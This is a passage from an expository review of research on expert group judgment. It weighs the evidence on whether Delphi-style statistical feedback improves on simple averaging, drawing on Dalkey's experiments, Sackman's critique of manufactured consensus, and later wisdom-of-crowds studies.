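The experiment also provides evidence about dominant members. The researchers calculated how accurate each group would have been if it had adopted its most confident member's answer, and the real groups' answers were more accurate. In a repeat with 100 students, participants rated sharing arguments and reasoning together as the biggest contributor to their agreement, averaging 7.7 out of 10. Following whoever sounded most confident came second. Confident people evidently did have influence, but it didn't stop these groups from improving. However, the groups had five members and a minute to talk, and a long meeting gives a dominant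 member more opportunity to sway the others. Larger groups may also do worse. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work by Baccini and colleagues (2023) in which small groups were more likely than larger ones to track the truth.

Navajas and colleagues did not run a Delphi group, so their experiment doesn't show that a minute of discussion is more accurate than anonymous feedback. Dalkey's 1968 experiment was similar to theirs in that people talked in eight separate groups and he took one median from all of them. Discussion made no clear difference in his experiment, possibly because all his subjects had seen the same medians and quartiles before they talked. That would have pulled the groups towards a common figure and left fewer independent errors to cancel.

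## Does feedback improve on simple averaging?

The first round of a Delphi exercise is simple averaging, in which an organiser collects private estimates and takes their median. This already avoids the talkative members and the pressure to agree that come with a meeting. The later rounds are worth having only if they make the median more accurate, because they take up more of the experts' time and delay the result. *Group Judgment Technology* put the delay for a three-round study by questionnaire at up to six months.

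### From the first round to the second

In 1968 Dalkey tested whether feedback improves on simple averaging, using paid students, mostly from UCLA. His report is inconsistent about the size of the experiments. The summary gives ten experiments and about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions, while the main text gives eleven experiments and close to 5,000 answers per round to some 300 questions. His main result covers eleven groups and 220 almanac questions. The groups saw the median and quartiles of their first answers and then estimated again. The median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51 and stayed the same on 80.

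When feedback changed the median, it improved it 89 times and worsened it 51 times, so 64 percent of the changes were improvements. If the questions were independent, chance would produce a split this uneven less than one time in a hundred. In each of the eleven groups, at least as many medians improved as got worse. This is stronger evidence than any Dalkey had against open discussion.

The gain was small, though, and Dalkey called it "not particularly impressive". Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, measured error as the natural logarithm of the median divided by the true answer, ignoring the sign. In the 1968 groups that received ordinary feedback, the average error fell from 1.04 to 1.00, which means that a typical median went from being wrong by a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.7. In three later sets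 of groups, the error also fell by only 4 or 5 percent.

Rowe and Wright counted twelve wins for Delphi over simple averaging and two for averaging. Even a small gain could produce such a lopsided count if it were fairly dependable.

Dalkey found that a group's median improved more after feedback when its first error was larger, and that medians that started very close to the truth tended to get worse. He suggested skipping the second round on questions where the first answer was probably good, if organisers could identify those questions.

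Dalkey and Brown also looked at 148 almanac questions on which the median had changed. The median improved on 78 of the 110 questions where it had started too low, but on only 10 of the 38 where it had started too high. The simplest reading is that medians tended to rise on the second round whether they had started too low or too high, and that this usually helped because students usually guessed too low. If so, part of the improvement was a crude correction for underestimation, which an organiser could make without a second round.

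Dalkey and Brown's forecasting experiment is more favourable to feedback. In May 1969, 151 students in eight groups forecast quantities such as the number of minutes the first American to leave the lunar landing module would spend on the moon. Each group answered 20 of the 40 questions, and Dalkey and Brown later found usable answers to 32. Of the 128 group medians on those questions, 45 improved, 14 got worse and 69 stayed the same. Among those that changed, medians that started too high improved about as often (14 of 18) as those that started too low (31 of 41), so a general upward drift can't explain the result. But the average error of the groups that gave single estimates fell only from 1.00 to 0.96.

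### Rethinking without feedback

People may improve an estimate just by thinking about it again, so an experimenter can't attribute the gain to feedback without a control group that answers twice and gets no feedback in between.

*Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts* (Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg, 1964; the second author is Olaf Helmer) reported an early experiment of this kind. As Dalkey described it in 1967, 23 people answered twenty almanac questions and revised their answers after feedback. A control group of 11 answered the same questions and then reassessed them without feedback or a reminder of their first answers. The control group's second answers were just as accurate, and on all but two questions its estimates converged about as much. The control group was less than half the size, and smaller groups usually have less accurate medians, so the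 result is worse for feedback than it looks.

Dalkey concluded that rethinking had been a major factor, but he did find one sign that feedback had an effect. In the feedback group, the middle half of the second-round answers always fell within the range of the middle half from the first round. In the control group, this happened on only 13 of the 20 questions.

The 1968 experiments suggested the opposite. Two groups answered a second time without feedback, one after half an hour and the other after 24 hours, and then received feedback before a third round. A comparison group received feedback before both the second and third rounds.

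| Number of medians (of 20) that got better or worse | Round 1 to 2 | Round 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour group | No feedback: 9 better, 9 worse | Feedback: 6 better, 6 worse |
| Comparison group | Feedback: 8 better, 5 worse | Feedback: 5 better, 4 worse |
| Half-hour group | No feedback: 4 better, 7 worse | Feedback: 9 better, 5 worse |

Dalkey wrote that the table "shows clearly" that groups without feedback either failed to improve or got worse, and that the same groups showed "definite improvement" once they had it. The first claim is fair, but the second is true of only one group. The 24-hour group did not improve when it received feedback, and a split at least as uneven as the half-hour group's 9–5 would occur by chance about 42 percent of the time.

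In the two groups combined, rethinking alone improved 13 medians and worsened 16, while the groups with feedback improved 89 and worsened 51. The difference favours feedback but falls just short of significance at the usual .05 level, even if every question counts as independent. The 1964 result also counts against feedback, so Dalkey had reasonable grounds for thinking that feedback adds something to rethinking, but he hadn't established it.

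### Holdouts and swingers

It isn't obvious why showing a group its median answer should improve that median. If everyone moved towards the median, the answers would bunch together and the median would stay where it was. It changes only when somebody crosses from one side to the other.

Dalkey's partial explanation divided each group into "holdouts", who kept their first answer to a question, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts' first answers tended to be closer than the swingers' to both the group's median and the truth. He used the geometric mean, which moves more readily than the median, so the example below averages logarithms.

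Suppose the true answer is 100, which is 2.0 in base-10 logarithms. Three holdouts average 2.1 (about 126) and three swingers average 3.0 (1,000), so the group's mean is 2.55 (about 355). After feedback, the holdouts stay at 2.1 and the swingers move halfway to the group's mean, to 2.775. The new mean is about 2.44 (roughly 274). Nobody has learned anything about the question, but the group's answer is closer to the truth because the people who moved had started further from it.

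The same arithmetic can also make the group's answer worse. If the true answer had been 1,000, the group would still have moved from 355 to 274, away from the truth. Whether feedback helps depends on whether the people who keep their estimates know more than the people who change them. They usually did in Dalkey's data, but a question with a tempting wrong answer might well reverse the pattern, since the people who give that answer may also be the most certain. According to *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, iteration and feedback can likewise lead a crowd to converge on a very poor answer.

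Dalkey acknowledged that his model explained only part of the improvement. If the holdouts start out more accurate than the whole group and the swingers only move towards the group's mean, the holdouts should remain more accurate. But the number of cases in which the whole group beat the holdouts rose from 94 in the first round to 125 in the second, so some of the swingers must have done more than move towards the mean.

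Dalkey compared people whose first answers were equally far from the median, and found that those further from the truth changed their answers more. He described this as two forces, a strong pull from the median and a weaker one from the true answer. The second force needs explaining, since nobody had told the students the true answer. Dalkey suggested that the second round brought out some information that the group hadn't expressed in its first answers, though he couldn't say how. One possible explanation is that a student who sees that an answer is unusually high looks for a reason and remembers something relevant. Another is that people with poor answers often realise that they are guessing and give way more easily.

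### Agreement grew faster than accuracy

Agreement among first-round answers is a useful sign of accuracy. Dalkey and Brown found that the spread of a group's first answers correlated with its error at 0.39 on almanac questions and 0.63 on forecasts, so the median is more likely to be far off when the spread is wide. Agreement is harder to treat as a sign of accuracy once answers have moved toward the median.

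Feedback makes the spread of answers a less reliable warning of error. In the 1968 data the spread shrank much more than the error did, and Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred". Dalkey and Brown found the same pattern in the forecasts. They divided each question's error by the spread of its answers, so a higher ratio meant that the error was larger relative to the disagreement. After feedback the ratio fell on only three of the 32 questions and rose on the others, typically by a factor of 1.8. Since the error itself hardly changed, the spread must have shrunk by nearly half on a typical question. The students' closer agreement would have made the forecasts seem far better after feedback, although they were only about 4 percent better.

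Sackman criticised Delphi on the same point, arguing that it produces agreement by feeding back the "correct" answer, because panellists know that the organisers will publish the median as their best estimate. Panellists with outlying answers also have reason to give in, since they have extra work to do and, by the third or fourth round, a few stubborn people may be all that keeps everyone else from finishing a dreary exercise. Sackman reserved the term "authentic consensus" for agreement that people reach by exchanging information and arguing, and he considered agreement produced by statistical feedback specious.

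An experiment by Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer, in Linstone and Turoff's handbook, gives him some support. Participants rated the importance of nine goals for a transport project, and after the first round the experimenters falsified the feedback on one goal, which was to keep costs down. Several people moved towards the false average. After the next round participants saw the real distribution, and most of the shift disappeared, although the ratings stayed slightly lower than before. The false figures had moved people without giving them any reason to change their minds. Participants who conformed most to the group also tended to be less satisfied with the process, and the experimenters wondered whether some had given in "only on paper". The exercise was about values, however, so nobody could say whether moving towards the group made an answer better or worse.

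Dalkey's data contradict part of Sackman's charge. Medians moved towards the truth much more often than away from it, and people with worse answers moved further than others who were equally far from the median. Feedback therefore produced more than conformity, and some of the movement carried information. But the data also support Sackman's main complaint. Most of the movement was towards the median, whether or not the median was right, so the final spread of a Delphi panel is poor evidence of how much its members know.

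The first round shows the experts' uncertainty more accurately than the final round, so organisers should publish it. In the 1951 bombing exercise, that would mean giving the very wide opening range at least as much prominence as the narrow final one.

### Reasons, percentiles and facts

Dalkey hoped to keep the pull of the truth and weaken the pull of the median by changing what people saw between rounds. In one experiment, group members whose second answers lay outside the first round's interquartile range wrote down their reasons, and the whole group read a summary before the third round. Four medians then improved and eight got worse. In a control group that saw only the statistics, four improved and one got worse.

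None of these differences was statistically significant. Dalkey nevertheless said "unequivocally" that the reasons had not increased accuracy, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one experiment with twenty questions. The conclusion is consistent with his first comparison of Delphi and discussion, in which the questionnaire groups also circulated reasons and did worse after the second round. Asking students additional questions related to the main one, and feeding back those answers too, helped in one experiment and seemed to hurt in another.

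His next idea was to withhold the median, so that people had no target to move towards, and to tell each person only where his or her answer stood in the group, for example higher than 80 percent of the others. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) tried this in *The Delphi Method, IV* and found no improvement over ordinary feedback.

The same report found that adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles raised accuracy significantly, and more people changed their answers. Dalkey and Brown later gave figures for groups that received an extra fact before the second round. The average error in these groups fell by 37 percent, from 1.28 to 0.81, or from a factor of about 3.6 to about 2.2. In the control groups, which received feedback alone, it fell by 5 percent over the same two rounds, from 1.20 to 1.14.

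This result is impressive, but it shows the value of briefing people well. An organiser who has a useful fact can send it out with the first questionnaire and take the median of the replies, without a second round. The fact also has to be true, as McGregor's misinformed forecasters showed.

The difference between reasons and facts may matter more for real panels than for Dalkey's students. He pointed out that his 1968 feedback experiments had only added opinions to other opinions. A student explaining a guess about telephones in Africa probably knows little that the others don't. An engineer explaining a forecast may mention a test result that nobody else on the panel has seen, which would be closer to the feedback that worked. Dalkey's results therefore give little support to circulating reasons for their own sake, but there may still be a good case for asking experts what evidence they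 have.

By about 1972, Dalkey's priorities had moved away from feedback. He and Shure reported much larger gains from using bigger groups, adding facts, correcting for bias and selecting more competent subgroups by their self-ratings, all of which an organiser could do in a single round. *Group Judgment Technology* also reported that a statistical answer effectively pools the different things members know, even if they never share them with one another. The proposal used this to explain why discussion had done poorly, but it explains equally well why feedback had added so little, since the first median already drew on much of what the group knew.

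### Does social influence help or hurt?

Psychologists and computational social scientists returned to the question decades later, usually without calling the procedure Delphi. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues had 144 students answer the same factual questions five times. Between rounds, some saw the average of the others' answers, some saw every answer and some saw nothing. The answers of students who received feedback converged, but their collective error did not improve. These students also became more confident, which worsens the false reassurance Dalkey had noticed.

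Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, reached a more favourable conclusion about feedback in a study of 1,360 people. Participants made an estimate and then revised it twice after seeing the average answer of their contacts in a network. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the groups' averages became more accurate even as individual answers grew more alike. When one person at the centre influenced everyone else, the group tended to move towards that person's answer, which could make its average more or less accurate.

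Their explanation is close to Dalkey's account of holdouts and swingers. People with less accurate first estimates revised them more, so in an evenly connected group the more accurate people had more influence on the final average. A central person can override this effect. The centralised network also tests the effect of a dominant individual more cleanly than Dalkey's experiments did, because the experimenters assigned the influential position and nobody could gain it by knowing more.

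The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that people converge when they see one another's answers, but their results differ on whether the average also improves. A gain like the 4 or 5 percent that Dalkey and Brown measured would be easy to miss with 144 students. Ordinary Delphi feedback also resembles Becker's evenly connected network more than the centralised one, since every member sees the same summary and every answer counts equally. The larger study is therefore the better guide to what a Delphi panel can expect, at least on questions where the people who know least are also the most willing to change their minds.
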